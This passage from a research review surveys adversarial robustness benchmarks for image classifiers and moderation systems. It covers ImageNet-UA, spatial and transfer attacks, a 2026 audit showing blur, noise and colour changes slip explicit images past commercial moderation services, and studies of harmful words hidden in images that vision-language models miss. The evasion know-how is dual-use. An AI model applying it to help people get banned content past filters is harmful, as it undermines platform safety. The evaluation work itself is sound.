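ConvNeXt-V2-large had no resistance to norm-bounded attacks but still beat both adversarially trained ResNets on UA2, so a model can have some robustness to the attacks in UA2 without any to norm-bounded ones. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large set of unlabelled images, has the highest UA2 score, but that score may be an overestimate. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the basic search for norm-bounded attacks with AutoAttack, a stronger collection of such attacks, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50's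 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. UA2 relies on the same basic search, so a stronger one might lower DINOv2's UA2 score as well.

A few other defences beat plain norm-based training. On CIFAR-10, adding the PixMix augmentation to adversarial training raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1%. A method that learns which noise to train on reached 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for the better of two norm-based networks. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best norm-based network scored 25.0%. Another network scored 29.5% after training with a penalty on unstable features and against perturbations limited by an estimate of how different two pictures look to people.

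### Random and optimised versions of the same edits

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran the distortions with random settings, which makes ImageNet-UA close to a corruption benchmark. The next table compares six versions of ResNet-50. Lower is better for ImageNet-C's mean corruption error, and higher is better for the other two columns.

| Training | ImageNet-C mCE | Random settings | Optimised settings (UA2) |
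|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| MixUp | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial, $p=\infty$ | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial, $p=2$ | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

The adversarially trained networks ranked last on ImageNet-C and under random settings, but first under optimised settings. Part of the gap under random settings comes from their lower clean accuracy. The $p=2$ network lost 12.9 points from its clean accuracy, while the ordinary network lost 20.9. But a filter's owner cares about how many images it classifies correctly, and the ordinary network classified more of them correctly unless the attacker optimised the edit.

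This may explain why Stimberg and colleagues found that adversarial training hurt against obfuscations. Their edits are fixed in advance, and adversarial training seems to help mainly against attackers who adapt their edits to the model. The two studies also use different edits, so this explanation is only likely. Conversely, DeepAugment with AugMix, which had the lowest error on ImageNet-C in Mintun and colleagues' comparison, had a UA2 of only 1.8%.

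### Searching with only the model's answers

An attacker who can't read the model's internals can still submit variations of an image and watch the results. Engstrom and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the attacker controls an angle and two shifts. Their grid search and random tries need only the model's outputs. The random tries don't have to adapt to those outputs, since the attacker can draw all ten positions beforehand and keep whichever one works.

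For rotations and shifts, trying 775 combinations lowered accuracy far more than following gradients did. On ImageNet-UA, the gradient search was more effective. A random search with 1,000 tries per picture left accuracy at 74.1% on a model that Kaufmann and colleagues don't name, while the gradient search cut it to 7.2%. The difference is probably due to the number of settings, because a grid can cover an angle and two shifts fairly well but can't cover the separate intensities of many snowflakes.

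Engstrom and colleagues also tried to defend against the search. Adding random rotations and shifts to training left ImageNet accuracy at 34% against the strongest attack. They then tried training on the most damaging of ten random positions for each picture, which made training take about six times as long. They also tried taking a majority vote over several randomly moved copies of each upload. Their best model reached 56%. Robustness to tiny pixel changes gave no protection against rotation, and combining the two kinds of change lowered accuracy more than either did alone.

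### A contest with human judges

ImageNet-UA and the spatial search both limit the attacker to a known family of edits. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without that limit. Attackers could submit any image that human judges unanimously agreed was obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle.

The defending model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. An attacker won by finding one unambiguous picture that the model mislabelled. Attackers would have the model's weights and code, and could submit up to ten images a day. The organisers planned to publish the attacks every week, and any new defence would have to withstand all earlier attacks. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool.

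Human judges can decide whether an edit preserves the content, at least for two classes that are hard to confuse. Using them makes the test expensive, so the organisers limited submissions. A single mistake defeats a defence in the contest, however many attacks it has stopped, so the contest measures something different from accuracy.

The contest let a model abstain on every attack, provided it answered correctly on 80% of a private set of clean pictures. A platform's filter could abstain by sending doubtful uploads to moderators, but if it abstained on every captioned image and collage, it would send them far too many. The contest wouldn't have penalised such a model, because the clean pictures were ordinary photographs.

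Before the main contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One was a grid of rotations and shifts. The other two, SPSA and the boundary attack, are pixel-level attacks that use the model's outputs but not its gradients. The scores below are percentage accuracies when a model may skip a fifth of the pictures, and they come from Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an index copy of the organisers' project page.

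| Model | Clean | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on the contest's extra images | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100.0 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADESv2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On the easy task of telling birds from bicycles, the ImageNet-trained ResNet handled corruptions almost perfectly but failed on over 98% of the images altered by the SPSA attack. An attacker can cause such failures without access to the model's internals, though this can take a great many queries.

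Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted LLR_ADV_TRAIN, the entry with the perfect score, in December 2019. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying its claim to have solved the warm-up and preparing to launch the full contest. The full contest seems never to have launched. In December 2025, Good First Issue's index entry *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* still listed September 2020 as the date of the last change to the project's code. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of general robustness. Brown and colleagues had expected some defences to fit the three fixed attacks but fail against others, and they meant the full contest to expose those defences.

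### When the attacker has to guess the model

Many evaders can't access the filter's internals or query it freely. They can instead train their own model, called a surrogate, optimise an edit against it, and hope that the edit transfers to the filter. When Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tried to test large companies' models through their public interfaces in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they didn't know the models' training data, architecture or number of training examples per class.

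DUMB stands for three things an attacker may not know about the target model: dataset sources, model architecture and balance of classes. Each can match or differ between attacker and defender, which gives eight conditions. Alecci and colleagues collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). For each task they trained 24 networks, covering both sources, three architectures and four class mixtures from 50/50 to 20/80. They then attacked every network with examples crafted on each of the 24. The surrogate and target were the same network in only 24 of the 576 pairings per task.

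One study tested seven computed attacks and six simple edits: blur, Gaussian noise, black and white specks, greyscale, inverted colours and a black square. The researchers tuned the strengths on the attacker's own model. The computed attacks worked much better when attacker and defender shared an architecture, even if their data differed, and mostly failed when the architectures differed. The best computed attack, which was designed to transfer, succeeded almost every time in four of the eight conditions on the men-or-women task. Attacks transferred poorly on bicycles and motorbikes, which the networks could tell apart almost perfectly.

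Alecci and colleagues compared every simple edit with every computed attack in each condition, making 336 comparisons per task. The simple edit did better in 79 comparisons for bicycles and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women, mostly where the architectures differed. It did better because the computed attacks had become so weak. The researchers call simple obfuscation a solid technique for an attacker without access, which seems generous because they also report that the simple edits were generally not effective against these networks. They set the limits with a similarity index rather than human viewers, requiring an average score of at least 0.4, where 1 means identical. That threshold allows heavy damage.

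Class balance had a surprisingly large effect. When one class made up only 20% of the training pictures, attackers could easily get its pictures classified as the common class, but could hardly do the reverse. Banned pictures are usually rare, so a filter trained on a similar imbalance would be easy to trick into allowing them.

Visible optimised edits may transfer to other models better than DUMB's computed attacks do. Kaufmann and colleagues optimised distortions against each of four networks and tested them on all four, using 1,000 photographs. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, which was 75.2% on the undistorted photographs.

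| Attack | Random settings | Optimised against another network | Optimised against ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8 | 29.2–38.1 | 3.1 |
| Pixel | 74.1 | 45.3–53.3 | 4.8 |
| Glitch | 55.8 | 15.6–31.7 | 10.0 |
| Wood | 55.7 | 55.7–57.8 | 30.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.3 |
| Mean of all eight | 56.4 | 37.0–43.2 | 13.2 |

How much an attacker gains from access to the model depends heavily on the edit. Random snow barely reduced accuracy, but snow optimised for a different network cut it by at least half. Optimised wood grain didn't transfer between networks at all. Kaleidoscope's random polygons fooled ResNet-50 nearly every time without optimisation, and raters could still name the object in 93% of the optimised versions.

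ResNet-50 was the easiest of the four models to attack through a surrogate. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny had a mean accuracy of 74.7% under random settings, 65.3–67.7% under transferred attacks and 12.2% under direct attacks. The accuracies under direct attack in this experiment are also higher than ResNet-50's 1.6% in the main results, so the attacks here were probably weaker.

### How much access should a benchmark assume?

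The case for optimised attacks is that a defender can't count on the attacker's ignorance. Some filters are open-source, surrogate models work at least partly, and someone who finds an effective edit can share it with people who have no technical skill. A fixed set of edits also gives developers a stable target, and a model can do well on it without resisting new edits.

However, attackers rarely have full access to a model's internals. The evaders whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied seem to manage with simple tricks, and platforms can hinder attackers by delaying responses or closing accounts. A defence that scores well under full access may also lose too much accuracy on unedited images to be worth using, since most of the uploads a filter handles are ordinary. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s lost about 20 points of clean accuracy, and their UA2 was still below 14%.

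Testing with random edits instead of optimised ones can reverse the ranking of models. A platform that chose among the six ResNet-50s by their results under random edits would reject the two that did best under optimised ones. That is probably the right decision if attackers mostly copy tricks from each other, but probably the wrong one if they can query the platform's filter thousands of times or have a copy of it.

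A benchmark could avoid settling this by reporting accuracy at several levels of access. Engstrom and colleagues already report separate figures for one random try, the best of ten and a search of 775. A platform that blocks an account after ten rejected uploads could use the figure closest to its own situation, although an evader with many accounts would get more than ten tries.

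## How do current moderation services and vision-language models respond to deliberate edits?

Commercial moderation services can miss banned pictures after simple edits, even if the uploader knows nothing about the service. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori et al., 2026) audited three services that developers can use to check uploaded images: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. Each returns scores or likelihoods for categories such as sexual content or violence. The audit dates from July 2026 and used about 600,000 queries.

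The researchers applied two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise, all adjustable in strength, and three fixed colour changes. None of these edits uses the service's responses or a surrogate model, so they simulate an evader with less access than most of the attackers in the previous section.

The measure is the attack success rate. If $f(x)$ is the service's decision on picture $x$ and $T$ is the transformation,

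$$\mathrm{ASR}(T) = \frac{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe and } f(T(x))=\text{safe}\}}{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe}\}} .$$

The researchers compared the services on 1,000 explicit pictures from LSPD, a large dataset for detecting pornography. The fixed colour changes had success rates from 0.81% to 43.97%. One of these changes got about 6% of flagged pictures past one service and 44% past another, so testing one service is a poor guide to how another will respond. With a moderate limit on damage to the picture, one of the adjustable edits succeeded on 30% to 46% of flagged pictures, depending on the service.

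Alecci and colleagues conclude that switching from older classifiers to services based on large general-purpose models does not by itself make moderation secure. Their results support this, but they don't show whether the switch improved robustness. The audit includes no older version of any service for comparison, and although OpenAI says its service is built on GPT-4o, Amazon and Google disclose too little to tell what kind of model they use.

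### From a success rate to pictures that get through

OpenAI's service flagged 912 of the 1,000 explicit pictures before any edit and missed 88. One fixed colour change got 8.11% of the flagged pictures, about 74, past the service. If the service still misses the original 88 after the edit, 162 pictures pass in total.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 912 | 838 |
| Passed | 88 | 162 |

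A success rate of 8% can nearly double the number of explicit pictures that pass, from 88 to 162. The total of 162 assumes that the 88 pictures the service missed at first still pass after the colour change, which the success rate doesn't measure. If the service caught all 88 after the change, only 74 pictures would pass. Because of sampling error with 912 flagged pictures, the 95% range for the additional passes is roughly 58 to 90.

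The other two colour changes had success rates of 4.17% and 1.32% on the same service. Someone who tried all three on every picture would get between 74 and 124 pictures past it, depending on how often the edits succeed on the same pictures.

Because the measure ignores initial misses, a lower success rate doesn't always mean a better filter. An example with two invented filters shows this.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
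|---|---|---|
| Banned pictures flagged before the edit, out of 1,000 | 500 | 950 |
| Attack success rate | 4% | 10% |
| Additional pictures that pass | 20 | 95 |
| Total that pass if initial misses remain | 520 | 145 |

Filter A has the lower success rate but lets through more than three times as many banned pictures. Readers therefore need to know the share of banned pictures flagged before the edit to interpret the success rate, and Alecci and colleagues report it.

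These figures don't measure how many pictures would reach viewers on a real platform. The researchers sent images directly to the services, whereas a platform may also use copy detection, human reviewers and penalties for repeat offenders. For this reason, they recommend using such services as one of several layers of moderation.

### False alarms

A filter that flagged every picture would have an attack success rate of zero, but no platform could use it. The comparison of the three services used only explicit pictures, so it can't show how many harmless uploads each service would block.

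Part of the difference between the services may come from how the researchers defined "unsafe". Amazon and Google don't return a plain safe-or-unsafe decision, so the researchers counted a picture as unsafe if Amazon's service returned any moderation label, or if Google's rated any relevant category "likely" or "very likely". A stricter rule would usually make evasion harder and cause more false alarms.

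*UnsafeBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Qu, Shen and colleagues, shows how much false alarms can matter. The researchers labelled its 10,146 real and AI-generated images as safe or unsafe in 11 categories. In the hate category, they compared GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, with Q16, a smaller open-source classifier.

| | Hateful images missed | Safe images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
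| GPT-4V | 14.4% | 42.5% |
| Q16 | 30.6% | 16.6% |

GPT-4V missed fewer than half as many hateful images, but it wrongly flagged more than twice as many safe ones. If one upload in 100 were hateful and these rates held, only about 2% of the images GPT-4V flagged would be hateful. The false alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary uploads, because the safe images in UnsafeBench came from searches for unsafe content and many are borderline.

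A related problem is that the audit uses the service's own first decision as the baseline instead of the datasets' labels. This avoids blaming an edit for a disagreement about policy, but some of the flagged pictures may have been harmless. If an edit makes the service pass one of those, the audit counts the corrected mistake as a successful attack.

### Kinds of harm

The rest of the audit covers only OpenAI's service, which is free and so practical to test at scale. Besides LSPD, Alecci and colleagues used the sexual, violent and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench and all of Hateful Memes, a Meta dataset of pictures with captions. The last column of the table gives the range for the three fixed colour changes.

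| Dataset | Images | Flagged before the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPD | 1,000 | 912 (91.2%) | 1.3–8.1% |
| UnsafeBench, three categories | 3,010 | 704 (23.4%) | 16.3–34.7% |
| Hateful Memes | 11,605 | 1,337 (11.5%) | 13.6–21.5% |

The edits were much more successful on UnsafeBench and Hateful Memes than on the explicit pictures. This may be because more of the flagged pictures in these two datasets were borderline, so a small change in the service's score was enough to reverse the decision, but the audit doesn't test this. Both datasets also contain harmless images, so the low shares of flagged images are not detection rates.

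In UnsafeBench, edited self-harm pictures got through most often, followed by sexual ones. Edited violent pictures got through least often at most levels of permitted damage. These results average over all the edits and come from 704 flagged pictures split among three categories, so they are weaker evidence than the results for LSPD.

The result for Hateful Memes is harder to interpret because, according to OpenAI's documentation, the service detects hate and harassment only in text input, and the researchers submitted each meme as an image. If the documentation is right, the service flagged these memes for other reasons, such as violence or sexual content. The edits changed many of its decisions, but this is little evidence of how well it detects hateful combinations of words and pictures. The researchers had left the hate category out of their UnsafeBench test because the service doesn't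 support it for images.

### Similar structure and recognisable content

An adjustable edit can defeat any filter if it is strong enough to destroy the picture. To limit the damage, Alecci and colleagues used multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), a standard measure that compares two versions of a picture patch by patch at several sizes. It combines their brightness, their contrast and their structure, which is the pattern of lighter and darker pixels. Two identical pictures score 1. For a patch $a$ in the original and the matching patch $b$ in the edited version, the structure part is

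$$s(a,b) = \frac{\sigma_{ab} + c}{\sigma_a \sigma_b + c}.$$

Here $\sigma_{ab}$ measures how much the two patches lighten and darken in the same places, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ measure how much each patch varies, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from the constant, the formula is the correlation between the patches.

The researchers set a minimum similarity $\tau$ and, for each picture, used the strongest tested version that met it:

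$$\varepsilon_\tau(x) = \max\{\varepsilon : \text{MS-SSIM}(x, T_\varepsilon(x)) \ge \tau\}.$$

This puts blur and noise on a common scale, which their own settings don't share. The 30% to 46% success rates mentioned earlier are for a minimum similarity of 0.6. Lowering this minimum raised success rates because it allowed stronger edits.

However, structural similarity doesn't reliably show whether people can still recognise the content. A photographic negative reverses light and dark, so its patches correlate negatively with the original and its structural similarity is very low, yet people can often tell what it shows. If someone covers the one small area that makes a picture explicit, the banned content is gone, but the overall similarity stays high because most patches remain identical.

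The limit applies only to the four adjustable edits. For the fixed colour changes, Alecci and colleagues rely on their own judgement that the content remains recognisable. That judgement is plausible for simple colour changes, but they report no test with independent viewers for either group of edits.

A further experiment, with no similarity limit, measured the weakest tested setting at which OpenAI's service passed each explicit picture. For each adjustable edit, between 86% and 100% of the flagged pictures passed at one or more strengths. These rates overstate what an evader could achieve, since some pictures may have passed only after the edit had made them useless. But many passed at low or moderate strengths, and an uploader could search for the weakest sufficient edit in the same way.

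### What makes the audit a test of deliberate edits?

The audit differs from corruption benchmarks mainly in its task, which is to detect banned content, and in what it counts as success. An edit succeeds if it changes the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", since an uploader has no reason to want the opposite change. The edits are similar to those in corruption benchmarks. ImageNet-C includes two of the same kinds of noise, and one of the same blurs is among its extra corruptions for tuning. VLM-RobustBench includes inverted colours.

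The audit's edits only partly match those used in real evasion. They include noise and blur but not covering part of the picture or rotating it, which were also common in the pornographic advertisements that Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected. The audit also does not test combinations of edits.

The audit also cannot show how much services have improved since 2018. Google's service flagged 98.5% of the unedited explicit pictures in 2026, a far higher share than it caught of those advertisements. The two sets are not comparable, however, because every advertisement had already got past at least one detector.

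### HateProof and edited memes

A fuller test would apply the same edits to harmless images and count the false alarms. Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *HateProof*, with three models for detecting hateful memes. They applied nine simple edits to the text, the picture or both, in hateful and harmless memes. They scored the models on the edited memes using macro-F1, which penalises both missed hate and false alarms.

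The effect depended heavily on the dataset. Averaged over the nine edits, the models lost 0.8% to 2.2% of their score on Hateful Memes, 3.0% to 6.0% on a set of misogynistic memes, and 7.4% to 9.9% on HarMeme, a set about Covid-19 and American politics. The largest loss was 28.2%, on HarMeme, although the paper's abstract mentions only drops of up to 10%. The 28.2% figure is imprecise because HarMeme's test set has only 354 memes. Edits to the whole picture usually lowered scores more than edits to its text, and a few text edits raised the score slightly.

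Aggarwal and colleagues then tried two defences without training on the nine edits themselves. One used AugLy, Meta's library of user edits, to make altered copies of the training memes, and taught the model to represent each meme and its copy similarly. On average, this made the model worse on edited memes in all three datasets. The other, a form of adversarial training that perturbs the model's internal features rather than the pixels, helped slightly on two datasets.

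Averaging the two defended models' predictions worked best overall, but on HarMeme it reduced the average loss only from 9.9% to 9.1%. It also did not work on the misogynistic memes, a failure *HateProof* attributes to the poor quality of the original images. These models predate today's large vision-language models, so the paper is mainly useful as an early example of a test that counts both kinds of error.

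### UnsafeBench and small perturbations

UnsafeBench also tests robustness, but mostly to changes too small to see. Qu, Shen and colleagues took images that each classifier had labelled correctly and added either random noise or one of three computed perturbations. No colour value could change by more than 1% of the full range. The table gives the percentage of real photographs that four of the seven classifiers still labelled correctly.

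| Classifier | Random noise | Most damaging attack | Mean of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 100.0 | 0.0 | 29.9 |
| Q16 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 41.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5 | 16.3 | 56.3 |
| LLaVA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 72.5 |

InstructBLIP and LLaVA are open vision-language models, and the other two are conventional classifiers. The mean makes these classifiers look more robust than they are. Q16 averages 41.7%, but an attacker who could compute the most damaging perturbation would defeat it almost every time.

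The vision-language models did better, and the researchers credit the models' large pre-trained components. Part of the advantage may come from the attack, which had to steer a written answer towards a particular verdict and stopped after at most 100 steps. A stronger attack might have found more failures. Fine-tuning LLaVA on the UnsafeBench images raised its mean to about 95% on that dataset's test images, but the researchers did not test whether this also helps against visible edits.

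A small experiment in the same paper comes closer to deliberate, content-preserving edits. The researchers made nine variations of each of 40 unsafe photographs, six by repainting it in an artistic style at different strengths and three by arranging it in grids of different sizes. They then checked by hand whether the content had survived, and kept 17 photographs with all nine variations of each, 153 in total. They seem to have dropped a photograph if any of its variations had changed the content, which would mean that more than half failed the check.

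On the remaining images, three older classifiers generally did worse as the style became stronger or the grid finer. The experiment used only 17 originals, too few to give reliable failure rates. It does show why human review is necessary, since without it the benchmark would have counted some damaged pictures as successful evasions.

### Harmful words hidden in pictures

Some people evade moderation by hiding banned content in an innocent-looking picture. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) presents CamHarmTI, a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models can find a harmful word that a person can see. It has over 4,500 posts covering hate speech, threats, harassment, extremism and the promotion of self-harm. Each post pairs a sentence that is missing a word with a picture that contains it. Objects may spell out the word, the arrangement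 of a scene may suggest it, or slight differences in brightness may form its letters.

Most of these pictures are made from scratch to carry a message, not edited from an existing image. Gilmer and colleagues call such inputs content-constrained. They still test the same weakness as obfuscations do, which is a difference between what people and models can see.

Four people each looked at 300 posts, knowing there was a word to find. The models were also told that the image contained text. The table shows the percentage of words that the people and some of the 12 models recognised.

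| | Plain text | Objects | Scene | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | 97.0 | 95.8 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 90.6 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7 | 84.4 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.0 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | Not reported | 97.8 | 89.3 | 76.4 |

The models could usually read words made of objects but almost never found words in the other two kinds of picture. No model recognised more than 2.1% of the words in scenes. The paper's abstract gives that figure for GPT-4o, but its results table gives it for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model.

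People who don't know about the hidden words also miss some of them. In a separate test, 114 participants judged six posts without being told to look for anything. They recognised the posts as harmful in 64% to 89% of cases, depending on the kind of picture and the device, so such a message would not reach every viewer. The estimate is rough because the test used only two posts of each kind and only 17 participants used a desktop computer.

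The test of whether a post is harmful includes no harmless posts, which is the same gap as in the 2026 audit. LLaVA-1.5-13B called 38.9% of the posts with scenes harmful but could read the hidden word in only 0.4% of them, so it had no good basis for most of those correct answers. Word recognition is a more informative measure because a model can't succeed at it by labelling every post harmful.

### Training and a second look

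Li, Zhou and colleagues trained two small models to recognize hidden words, using 500 examples of each of three kinds of picture and changing only the part of the model that processes images. Word recognition rose by an average of 56 percentage points across both models and all three kinds of picture, while scores on a general test of vision and language hardly changed. Adding three solved examples to the instructions had almost no effect on the three models the researchers tried.

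The models evidently could learn to recognize these words. But they were trained and tested on the same three kinds of camouflage, just as the networks trained on all 19 of Stimberg and colleagues' training obfuscations were tested on kinds already used in their training. The result therefore doesn't show how the models would do on a new kind, and the test has no harmless posts to show whether false alarms increased.

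*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in moderation classifiers. It tested six of them on 1,571 generated scenes that concealed slurs or hate symbols. The best one, Q16, detected 20.9% of the slurs and 24.5% of the symbols, compared with 69.6% and 84.6% when the same messages appeared openly.

Most of the other classifiers failed more because of limited coverage than poor robustness. Four of the six, including Google's and OpenAI's services, detected at most 44% of the messages even in plain view. A classifier that doesn't recognise a hate symbol on a white background can't be expected to find it hidden in a landscape. The two problems can be separated by comparing these results with those for hidden messages.

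Newer models have the same difficulty. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Qwen3-VL models let through between 84% and 99% of 1,700 images with harmful content that human annotators could read. All of these models date from 2025, so it is unclear how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

One promising defence is to give the model an altered copy of the image along with the original. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that shrinking a picture made hidden words easier for models to recognise, much as stepping back helps a person. Qu, Yang and colleagues got a significant improvement by blurring the picture and then raising its contrast. Blurring helps here because it removes distracting detail, although it helped advertisers evade filters in 2018.

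No single alteration is likely to suit every upload, since a blur that reveals a large hidden word would erase small print. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) therefore propose a system that makes several versions of an image, selects which to trust and looks for a hidden message in them. They report that it does substantially better than using the original or any one fixed alteration.

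Checking more versions of an image also increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten versions had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 10% of harmless images would be flagged at least once. Chen and Soydaner's system separately judges whether the recovered message is harmful, which should prevent some of these errors.
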